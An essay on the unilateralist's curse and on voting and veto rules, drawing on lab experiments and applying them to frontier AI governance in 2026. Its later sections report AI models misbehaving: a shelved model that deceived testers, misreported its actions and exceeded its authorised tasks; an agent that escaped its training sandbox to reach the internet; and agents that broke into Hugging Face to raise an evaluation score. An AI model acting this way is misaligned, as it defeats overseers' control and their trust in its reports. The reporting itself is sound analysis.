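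The actors can also talk to one another. In theory, this should settle the matter, since the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners can't disagree if they start from the same prior beliefs and their current beliefs are common knowledge among them. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the result helps much in practice, because real people start from different priors and often still disagree after a thorough briefing. The actors also may not know who the others are, and sometimes, as with the scientists and their virus, sharing the information is itself the act in dispute.

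When talking fails, people can keep their own opinions but let a norm decide what they do, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". The simplest example is letting the tallest person decide, which scores 0.282, the same as any single decider. Bostrom and colleagues say this rule nearly matches the threshold method, but that seems generous, since the threshold method scores 0.332. People need to know who is tallest, but they don't have to estimate μ, σ or N. The rule offers no protection if the tallest person is biased, and Bostrom and colleagues think people are very unlikely to accept it.

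A majority vote does better, at 0.352, and people already regard voting as fair. *Unilateralist*, a 2012 post to the ExI mailing list, suggests that adopting the threshold halves the loss of a single decider, that a majority vote halves it again, and that sharing estimates helps only slightly more. For five actors, the reductions are smaller. The loss is 0.117 with one decider, 0.067 with the threshold, 0.047 with a majority vote and 0.035 with averaging, so voting provides most of the benefit of communication.

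If a vote is impossible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest acting only if one judges that a majority of those able to act would be in favour. This works as well as a real vote if everyone predicts the others correctly. But it restrains only actors who already know that they are unusually optimistic, because an actor with no information about the others has to predict their views from its own. Town A, with its estimate of +0.4, would expect each of the others to approve with a probability of about 56%, so it would predict a majority in favour and release the harmful fish.

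Actors can also defer to existing laws and customs, which often already prevent unilateral action. This fails where no authority covers all the actors. If each nation defers to its own laws, for example, the most optimistic nation decides. The actors may then have to create a procedure. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could jointly discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

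Any such procedure has to settle who gets a vote. Counting only those able to act is simple, but it may leave out people who judged the project a bad idea years ago and so never acquired the means to carry it out. The remaining voters would then lean towards approval. It also leaves out everyone else the decision would affect. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors, two of whom favour a project that would affect millions of people, almost all of whom think it harmful. They also describe five nations that could each alter the climate. Four agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They think there is a case for excluding the fifth nation, since it would influence the others without giving anything up. But the fifth could still act, so the four would be voting only on whether to act if it did not.

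## What people do in experiments when one person can impose or block

A stricter threshold protects a group only if its members use one. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do so, using eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to written scenarios, and laypeople played economic games. Everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would further it. The motivating case was horsepox, a relative of smallpox. One team synthesised its genome and published the work, making it public even though other researchers might have held back over biosecurity.

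People often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. This is close to what a naive actor does. Some people also declined events that looked desirable because they disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome. The tendency to impose was usually stronger, so people imposed too often. The dislike of sole responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could impose and they knew the stakes were high.

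The research does not appear to have been published in a journal. Lewis (2025) still listed it as a working paper on his March curriculum vitae, and his co-author Caviola's publication list gives it a new subtitle, *Unilateral decisions arise from failures of reasoning*, but no journal.

### The two-box game

In the fifth experiment, a prize is equally likely to be in Box A or Box B. The group opens Box A unless at least one player imposes Box B. Each player privately receives a signal that points to one of the boxes, with a strength (its chance of being right) between 51% and 100%. Each player commits to a threshold for how strong a signal for B must be for them to impose it. This description comes from *Unilateralist*, a simulation of the game that Kunal Baldava wrote in 2025, which shares only its title and subject with the mailing-list post.

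Suppose one of five players gets a signal that gives a 78% chance that the prize is in Box B. If she were deciding alone, she should open B. But her choice matters only if the other four don't impose. If each of them would have imposed on a signal of 76% or more, the fact that none did lowers the chance that the prize is in B from 78% to 33%, so she should leave Box A as the group's choice.

The best common threshold follows from the same reasoning. Write the threshold as a fraction t. If strengths are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, a player gets a signal for B above t with probability 1 − t² when the prize is in B, and (1 − t)² when it is in A. With N players, the two ways of losing are:

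Chance of imposing B when the prize is in A = 1 − (1 − (1 − t)²)^N

Chance of staying with A when the prize is in B = t^(2N)

The best t minimises the sum of the two. For two players it is exactly two-thirds, and it rises quickly as the group grows.

Participants' thresholds hardly rose as groups grew. Baldava approximates them with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 13.5 points and, for a one-cent prize, a mean of about 76 in a group of three. The mean rises by only 0.025 points for each extra player, so it would be less than half a point higher with twenty players than with three, although the best threshold is 19 points higher. The table shows what this pattern implies, but its figures for participants are less certain than those for the best threshold because they rest on Baldava's approximation.

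| Players | Best threshold | Share of players with too low a threshold | Group finds the prize, participants' thresholds | Group finds the prize, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 25% | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 74% | 45% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 66% | 80% | 86% |
| 10 | 89% | 83% | 73% | 89% |
| 20 | 93% | 89% | 61% | 93% |

A single player who opened whichever box her signal favoured would find the prize about 75% of the time. Groups of three to five do somewhat better, and groups of ten or more do worse.

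The participants were more cautious than the model's naive player, who imposes on any signal for B. Five naive players would find the prize only 62% of the time. A player with a threshold of 76 ignores about half of the signals for B. That much caution is roughly right for three players, but people seem to be just as cautious in a group of twenty. They may feel that 76% confidence is high enough without considering what the other players' silence would mean.

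If people don't adjust to the size of the group, the group can be made smaller. According to Baldava, Lewis and colleagues suggest limiting how many people are able to impose. In the table, cutting the group from twenty players to five raises the success rate from 61% to 80%, even though the players reason no better. Cutting it to one player lowers the rate to 75%. If five players each voted for the box their signal favours, a majority vote would succeed about 90% of the time.

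### The fear of being the only one to blame

A person who imposes is solely responsible only if nobody else imposes, which is also the only case in which their choice changes the outcome. Someone who worries about sole blame is therefore thinking about the case that should guide the decision, though not for the reason given in the theory. This may be why the worry partly corrects the unilateralist's curse.

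It is an unreliable correction, however. In a large group, people can more easily suppose that someone else will impose too and share the blame, so the worry probably fades just as the best threshold rises. It can also overshoot. In Baldava's approximation, raising the prize from one cent to one dollar raises the average threshold by about 4 points. With three players, the chance of wrongly imposing B then falls from 21% to 16%, but the chance of wrongly staying with A rises from 21% to 28%, so the group does slightly worse overall. With ten players the same 4 points help, and the success rate goes from 73% to about 78%. (Baldava applies the 4 points to groups of every size, so his simulation can't reproduce the finding that the effect depends on how many people can impose.)

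For the same reason, less over-imposing in a small group isn't necessarily an improvement. In this game a missed prize is exactly as bad as a wrong box, though someone who cares only about harmful actions would welcome it.

### Unanimous juries in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey gave groups of three or six people a jury's problem. Conviction required either a majority or a unanimous vote, and under unanimity any one member could block it. The researchers also varied whether members could deliberate before voting.

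*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* found that subjects under unanimity were about as willing to vote against their own impressions as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicted. But juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicted.

Both findings can hold at once, because unanimity can protect the innocent better than a majority does even when many jurors vote strategically. Suppose each of six jurors has an impression that is right 70% of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely. In the strategic equilibrium, 65% of the jurors with an impression of innocence vote to convict, and a jury that must be unanimous convicts 19% of innocent defendants. A jury that needs four votes out of six, with everyone voting on their own impression, convicts only 7%. But the unanimous jury convicts fewer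 innocent defendants than the four-vote jury if fewer than about 49% of its jurors with an impression of innocence vote to convict.

This protection leads to more mistaken acquittals. At 49%, the unanimous jury acquits 63% of guilty defendants, compared with 26% for the majority. Likewise, in the towns example, five or six people with vetoes who correct only partly will still reject many good proposals.

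Guarnaschelli and her colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the group verdicts by allowing for error. They used a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose the better option more often than the worse one and make mistakes less often when the consequences are worse. Such errors matter a good deal when one vote can decide the outcome. If six jurors all mean to convict and each has a 5% chance of voting the wrong way by mistake, the defendant goes free 26% of the time. Under the one-can-act rule, errors make action more likely, since a single mistaken yes commits everyone.

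The earlier experiments gave subjects exact probabilities, which real jurors and committee members never receive. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, withheld the probabilities behind subjects' information and found that they could still vote strategically. This makes it less likely that strategic voting is an artefact of letting subjects calculate from stated probabilities, but it doesn't show that people hold back by the right amount.

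### Majority rule with a veto

Under ordinary unanimity, a member with a slight doubt must either sign, which hides the doubt, or refuse, which blocks the proposal. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, analyse a rule with a third option. Each member votes yes, no or veto, and the proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes. A member with a slight doubt can then vote no, which counts as one vote against and lets the result also depend on the other members' evidence.

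The model has two kinds of member. Some share a common goal and differ only in their information, like the five towns. Others would lose from the proposal whatever the facts turn out to be. The group wants to go ahead only if nobody would be worse off. Members of the second kind always use the veto, so if one is present, the proposal fails however the others vote. The others can therefore vote as if everyone shared their goal.

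The next table applies this to five towns. Each town's impression is right 75% of the time, good and bad proposals are equally common, and the stakes are equal. The last column covers a proposal that is good for four towns but bad for the fifth, which knows the proposal is bad for it.

| Rule | Wrong decisions if all five share a goal | Chance that the other four override the losing town |
|---|---|---|
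| Unanimity, naive voters | 38% | 0 |
| Unanimity, strategic voters | 29% | 0 |
| Majority | 10% | 74% |
| Majority with a veto | 10% | 0 |

Adding the veto gives the towns the accuracy of a majority vote and the protection of unanimity. Bouton and colleagues prove more generally that, for any values of the model's parameters, their rule is at least as good as both unanimity and majority, and strictly better than at least one of them. They also show that no member can expect to do worse under their rule than under unanimity, even after learning its own interests and information. They therefore think bodies that now require unanimity should be able to switch fairly easily.

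Members who share the common goal should sometimes veto too, but only when a bad signal is much stronger evidence than a good one. Suppose a safety inspector's warning is almost never wrong, but the absence of a warning means little because most inspectors would miss the defect. One warning then outweighs several favourable reports, and whoever has it should veto. When good and bad signals are equally reliable, as with the 75% impressions above, no member who shares the common goal should veto.

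Majority with veto is equivalent to unanimity with abstentions, provided that yes votes must also outnumber abstentions. Without that quorum, an abstention helps a proposal as much as a yes vote, so unanimity with abstentions works like plain unanimity. Many bodies call the version without a quorum "consensus". Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018) reports that the economists advise NATO, the South American trade bloc Mercosur and, for most of its sensitive topics, the Council of the European Union to consider adopting majority with veto.

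The proof assumes that members don't talk before voting and that they veto only when the theory says they should. The second assumption seems weaker. If one in five of the towns with an unfavourable impression vetoed instead of voting no, the towns would lose 23% of good proposals to vetoes alone. Bouton and colleagues' 2014 paper is theoretical, and so is the abstract of the published version, *Get rid of unanimity rule* (2018), which claims efficiency in "a broad class of situations". The team's laboratory work is in a separate paper, *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, listed alongside the theory in Bouton and colleagues' library entry.

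A voting rule that is optimal in theory can do worse than another when people use it, so there is reason to test it first. Freer, Martinelli and Wang, in *Collective Experimentation*, studied votes on a risky policy whose winners and losers emerge over time. In their model, the best procedure requires a unanimous vote to abandon the policy at an intermediate stage, so a single supporter can keep it going, and then decides by simple majority at the end. In the laboratory, using a simple majority at both stages gave better results.

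### From the laboratory to institutions

The experts and the people who played for real money were different groups. In the experiments of Lewis and colleagues, policymakers, doctors and AI researchers judged scenarios, while laypeople played a game for prizes. In Baldava's version of the game, the prizes were a cent or a dollar. The scenario results suggest that professional experience doesn't remove the curse, and the game results suggest that careless answers to hypothetical questions don't fully explain it. Neither shows what a minister or a laboratory director would do with a career at stake. They might dislike sole responsibility much more then, and a 4-point shift between a cent and a dollar is a poor basis for estimating how much more.

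Institutions also let people talk. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen gives this as one reason not to abolish unanimous verdicts on the basis of his model alone, since the voting rule wouldn't matter if jurors had already shared everything they knew. It wouldn't matter for the five towns either if they had shared everything they knew, had the same goal and interpreted the evidence in the same way. But Feddersen adds that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people thought, so a veto may discourage the discussion that would make it harmless.

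Unanimity causes another problem when interests differ. Sauermann and Glassmann (2014) had groups decide how much to contribute to a public good, which benefits everyone but tempts each group to leave the contributing to others. Groups that decided by majority contributed about as much as individuals did, while groups that needed unanimity contributed significantly less. The groups could gain by giving less, so this isn't the unilateralist's curse. But an institution with a veto would probably experience both effects at once and have trouble telling them apart.

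None of these experiments gave the same people the same task under both rules. The jury experiment partly fills this gap, because a rule that lets one person block an outcome also lets that person impose the alternative. Under unanimity, any one juror can impose an acquittal, so a juror who votes to convict despite an impression of innocence is holding back from using that power, as a careful player does in the two-box game. Many people held back in both settings. The effect of group size is harder to compare, since a juror with only two possible impressions has no threshold to raise.

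Researchers could compare the two rules directly with a small change to the two-box game, so that the group opens Box B only if every player agrees. For ideal players this is the same problem with the boxes swapped. In a group of five, each player should agree to B unless they have a signal for A of at least 82%, and the group would find the prize 86% of the time under either rule. Any difference in the results would come from how people feel about imposing and blocking. If people block on weaker evidence than they need to impose, perhaps because no one blames them for a benefit that never arrived, the group will lose more under the one-can-block rule than under the one-can-impose rule.

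## Finding out who can act alone and who can block in frontier AI decisions

A player in the two-box game knows the rule before choosing. For decisions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, nobody announces a rule, and one company can face a different rule at each stage of the same project. Four questions usually show which rule applies:

1. Who can bring the outcome about alone?
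2. Who can stop it?
3. Does a block bind anyone but the blocker?
4. Can anyone undo the outcome?

The answers to the first two questions identify the rule and N. The third question distinguishes a veto from an abstention, which stops only the abstainer, and the fourth shows whether anyone could correct a mistake. The table gives short answers for six decisions as they stood in early December 2026.

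| Decision | Who can do it alone | Who can stop it | Does a block bind others? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Any developer with such a model | That developer or its government, beforehand | No | No |
| Offering a model through a company's own service | The developer | The developer, or a government with power over it | No other developer | Yes, except for what users have already done |
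| Starting a large training run | Any developer with enough chips | The developer, or whoever controls its chips | No | Mostly |
| Slowing the whole field down | Nobody | Any developer at the frontier | Yes | Yes, at any time |
| Approving a release inside a company | Nobody, if several people must sign | Each person who must sign | Only inside the company | Until the release |
| Approving a release as a regulator | The regulator, for its own territory | The regulator | Every company in its territory | Usually |

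### Publishing weights and selling access

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, and can train it further to remove its safeguards. Publishing the weights is the decision most like the towns' lake example, because one developer can do it alone, a refusal binds only the developer that refuses, and no later order can recall the copies.

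N is harder to count than it was for the lake. It includes every developer with a comparable model, so it rises as others catch up, and those that catch up later count as much as the first. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one published would be 47% with six developers and 88% with twenty.

Anyone who steals a model also adds to N. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a new model on the outputs of someone else's). Both measures would keep N small without improving anyone's judgment, as would the proposal of Lewis and colleagues to limit how many people can act alone.

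Many developers keep a model's weights on servers they control and sell access to the model. The developer can then withdraw the model, and in effect so can its government. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more powerful model open mainly to vetted organisations. Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown* explains that Anthropic shut Fable 5 down for everyone because it had no practical way to check the nationality of millions of users. In a statement quoted in Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch*, the company complained that the government had given no specific details of its concern. It believed that officials had learned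 of a way to bypass the model's safeguards.

Schenck (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added new filters and agreed to work more closely with government agencies on testing future models before release. The restriction was meant for foreigners, but it had also kept Americans out for 18 days. The directive covered only Anthropic's two models, so it didn't stop any other company from offering something similar. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June would have come too late to restrict access to the model.

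A developer can also block its own release. On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. The problem was partly a side effect of an improvement, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions.

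OpenAI's refusal bound no other developer. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November after nearly two months of work on stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This was the useful kind of repeated vote, because the company had test results from the first attempt and time to act on them.

### Starting a training run

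Any developer with enough chips, electricity and money can start a large training run. Lawmakers often define a large run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. A US House bill, the FRONTIER Act, and a failed Utah bill, HB 286, both set this threshold at 10^26. The Utah bill would have made the largest developers publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days. The House bill deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A developer can fulfil all these duties to inform others and still start the run. The European Union's AI Act, whose threshold is 10^25, likewise requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks but doesn't require them to get permission.

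Among outsiders, those who control the chips come closest to having a veto. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so. In November Congress was considering stricter controls in the annual defence bill. This kind of veto depends on enforcement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, mention allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped supply restricted chips to China.

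Switching off a training run and deleting the result may not undo its effects, because models now act during training. On 20 September an OpenAI agent (not GPT-6.1 Astra) that was supposed to train without internet access found a way round the restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models, and resumed training only after cutting off their internet access.

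In an earlier case, outsiders bore the consequences even though nobody had decided to release anything. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The fourth question should therefore be asked about the training run as well as the finished model. If the model can reach other people's systems, the decision to start training is already partly irreversible, and each developer makes it alone.

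### Approval inside a company

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Each company commits itself to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model during training and deployment;
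- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports.

None of the reviews in this list is a veto under the accord's published wording. The team and the board committee must see that the company fixes any problems, but the accord doesn't require anyone's approval before a release. A review becomes a veto only if the model can't be released until the reviewers approve it, and each company decides this for itself. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method.

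The same distinction applies to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes outsiders with the access of an employee, who would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. An evaluator's report may well embarrass a company into stopping, but this is only influence, which a company in a hurry can override.

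Suppose that companies did give each layer a veto. Inside a company the one-can-block rule would then apply, but across companies the one-can-act rule would still hold, because any company whose own approvers all agree can release. This is the mixed organisation of Sah and Stiglitz, with companies in place of their hierarchies. For n companies that each require k approvals, when each approver says yes with probability p, their formula becomes:

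Chance that somebody releases = 1 − (1 − p^k)^n

Take six companies, and let each approver pass a harmful release 30% of the time and a good one 70% of the time.

| Approvals in each of six companies | Harmful release goes ahead | Good release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 43% | 98% |
| 3 | 15% | 92% |
| 4 | 5% | 81% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 67% |

Requiring a second and third signature removes most of the danger while blocking few good releases. Each signature after that prevents fewer harmful releases and blocks more good ones.

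The chance of a harmful release depends heavily on the least careful company. It is 15% if all six companies require three approvals, and 39% if one of them requires only one. That company alone creates a 30% chance, so the total can't fall below that however many approvals the other five require. This is a reason to find out how the least careful company decides before studying the most careful one.

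The formula assumes that every judgment is independent, which is unrealistic because approvers in one company read the same test results and work for the same chief executive. If the three approvers in each company always agreed, harmful releases would go ahead 88% of the time, the same as with a single signature. Agreement between companies has the opposite effect. If the three approvers judged independently but all six companies reached the same three judgments, harmful releases would go ahead only 2.7% of the time (and good ones 34%), as if there were only one company. The true figure lies between these extremes. Raising k, the required number of signatures, therefore does little unless the added approver sees different evidence or has less to lose by refusing.

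### A slowdown that any developer can spoil

Any developer at the frontier can block a general slowdown by carrying on, so nobody can slow the whole field alone. This also means that carrying on follows the one-can-act rule, since one developer is enough to keep the field advancing.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the largest AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a one-sentence statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Two days later Notebookcheck counted 1,293 names, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The signatories asked for a way to check that everyone else had slowed down, but did not promise to slow down themselves. A developer needs such a check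 before its own restraint can achieve much.

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, no matter what the others do. But a slowdown is hard to achieve even without rivalry. Suppose six developers all want what is best for everyone, and each independently has a 90% chance of concluding that a slowdown is worthwhile. The chance that all six conclude this is 53%. Maintaining the slowdown is harder still, because each developer can leave at any time. If each independently had a 95% chance of staying in from one quarter to the next, the chance that all six were still in after a year would be 29%.

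One way round this is a conditional promise. A Lawfare article quotes a leading developer's statement that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Such a promise protects the developer from being the only one to stop. However, if every developer makes the same promise, each has a veto over the slowdown. If the promises instead took effect once five of the six agreed, the chance of success in the example would rise from 53% to 89%.

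The sixth would then carry on. As with states outside a treaty, this would matter only if the sixth was pivotal, which here means close to the frontier. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and others will find it hard to catch up. If so, N is 2 for now, and two developers who each agree 90% of the time would both agree 81% of the time. N would rise again as others caught up, which a slowdown would make easier.

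Amodei's essay, published in September, sorts its proposals by how many parties have to agree. A company can admit embedded evaluators on its own, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress need other companies in democratic countries to agree, and some forms also need the support of their governments. The last step needs agreement with authoritarian governments. The steps become harder in roughly that order. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the first within days, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

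Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. The Lawfare article argues that real and perceived uncertainty about antitrust rules discourages rival developers from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Governments are therefore among those who can stop a slowdown, because a competition authority could treat the agreement as a cartel. They can also decline to help. Alberto reports that Trump rejected the idea and that China dismissed it as coming from a "Cold War playbook".

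The developers also haven't settled what they would slow. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In his version, each developer decides about its own releases, and there is no common agreement for any of them to break. It would also not cover training, during which the incidents of July and September took place. Amodei never proposed a halt. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Legislation would replace unanimous agreement among developers with one government's decision, at least for the developers that government can reach.

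### Approval by a regulator

The European Union has the clearest legal power to block. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require its provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, as they would under a licensing system. The Commission's power covers every provider, but only within the EU. If a model runs on the developer's servers, a block could end all access to it there. If the weights have been published, the Commission could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but European users would keep the ones they already have.

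In the United States the formal procedure is weaker and the informal power may be greater. In June the president ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The firm reads the September accord as a move the other way, towards what the president called "self-policing". Fable 5 still went offline within days because export law already gave the government enough power to block it, which a search limited to licensing laws would have missed. The second question should therefore cover every power that officials could use, including those written for other purposes.

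How much a regulator's approval adds depends on what the companies already do. Suppose a regulator whose judgment is exactly as good as one internal approver's must sign before any company can release, and its single decision applies to all six. The alternative is for each company that already requires three signatures to add a fourth.

| Arrangement | Harmful release goes ahead | Good release goes ahead |
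|---|---|---|
| Six companies, three approvals each | 15% | 92% |
| The same, with a fourth approval in each | 5% | 81% |
| The same, with one regulator for all | 5% | 64% |
| Five companies with three approvals, one with a single approval | 39% | 96% |
| The same, with a fourth approval in the careful five | 33% | 92% |
| The same, with one regulator for all | 12% | 67% |

If all six companies are equally careful, the regulator gives about the same protection as another internal signature but blocks more good releases, because a mistaken refusal by the regulator stops every company at once. If one company is careless, the regulator cuts the chance of a harmful release to less than a third, while extra care by the other five barely changes it. The main reason for a common regulator is therefore the companies that would not adopt good procedures on their own, which are also the least likely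 to keep a voluntary accord.

### Does the strictest state set the rule for all?

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House objects to letting the most restrictive states "dictate national AI policy". In Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025), Trump says that companies can't be expected to get "50 different approvals from 50 different states". He told reporters that companies needed "one source of approval or disapproval", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*.

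Taken literally, this describes a one-can-block rule with N = 50. If each state approved a good product 98% of the time, all fifty would approve it only 36% of the time. The rule would apply only if a state's law required approval and the state's refusal took effect beyond its borders.

The first condition mostly fails. The fact sheet itself describes the state bills as a patchwork of "rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements". Utah's HB 286 was a bill of this kind, and in May Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices. Such laws cost companies money and may change how they build a product, but a company that obeys them can go ahead without approval from all fifty states.

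The second condition holds for only some duties. A company can switch off a feature in one state or leave the state altogether. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, that some services might withdraw where compliance becomes too difficult. Withdrawal would be bad for the state's residents, but the strict state would have blocked the service only within its own borders, leaving the other 49 states unaffected.

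Duties about how a company develops a model are different, because a developer trains a model once and can't follow one safety procedure for Utah and another for Ohio. If it wants customers in every state, it has to meet the strictest requirement, and everyone in the country then gets a model built to that standard. The claim is largely right here, provided that the strict state's market is worth keeping and the requirements are compatible. Sometimes two requirements conflict, so neither is the strictest. Schruers gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it.

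For development duties, then, the most worried legislature has something like the power of the most pessimistic town. If fifty legislatures judged independently with normally distributed errors, the most worried would on average be 2.25 standard deviations from the truth. But legislatures read the same news and copy one another's bills, so their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.6, the average would be about 1.4 standard deviations.

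Passing a law is also harder than casting a veto. Most states need a majority in each of two chambers and the governor's signature, so the states together form a mixed structure, in which any one of them can impose a rule but needs several approvals to do it. According to the CCIA's chief economist, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about 12% (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). He also estimates, based on his organisation's own assumptions, that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

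Outsiders can also influence those approvals. HB 286 cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The letter may not have been the only reason, but the federal government helped stop a strict state before it could set a rule for anyone.

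Congress could settle the matter by pre-emption, overriding state law with a federal rule that is either a ceiling no state may exceed or a floor states may build on. A ceiling binds all fifty states to one decision, including any mistake in it, while a floor still lets the strictest state set the rule for development duties. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would bar new state obligations on developers in the three areas it covers, which is close to a ceiling. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline that turned the clause into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

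None of this was law in early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The president's order directs the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court but doesn't repeal any. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, says the president has no power to repeal them. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

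### Sabotage as a veto

No legislature or regulator can overrule states in their dealings with each other, so any veto between them has to rest on force or the threat of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by being ready to sabotage them. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state seemed about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals could disable the project with covert cyberattacks on its training runs or, at the extreme, physical attacks on its data centres. The paper argues that the great powers are already in this position. Its recommendations for keeping deterrence stable include making clear in advance how a conflict would escalate and building data centres away from cities.

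If the threat of sabotage is credible, every capable rival has a veto over such a project. Unlike a permanent member of the Security Council, a saboteur needs no agreed rule, because it blocks the project by damaging it. The target can rebuild, so a successful block only delays the project and has to be repeated. A block is also uncertain. If each of three rivals independently had a 50% chance of noticing a project, deciding to attack and succeeding, there would be an 88% chance that at least one stopped it. If each had a 20% chance, that would fall to 49%.

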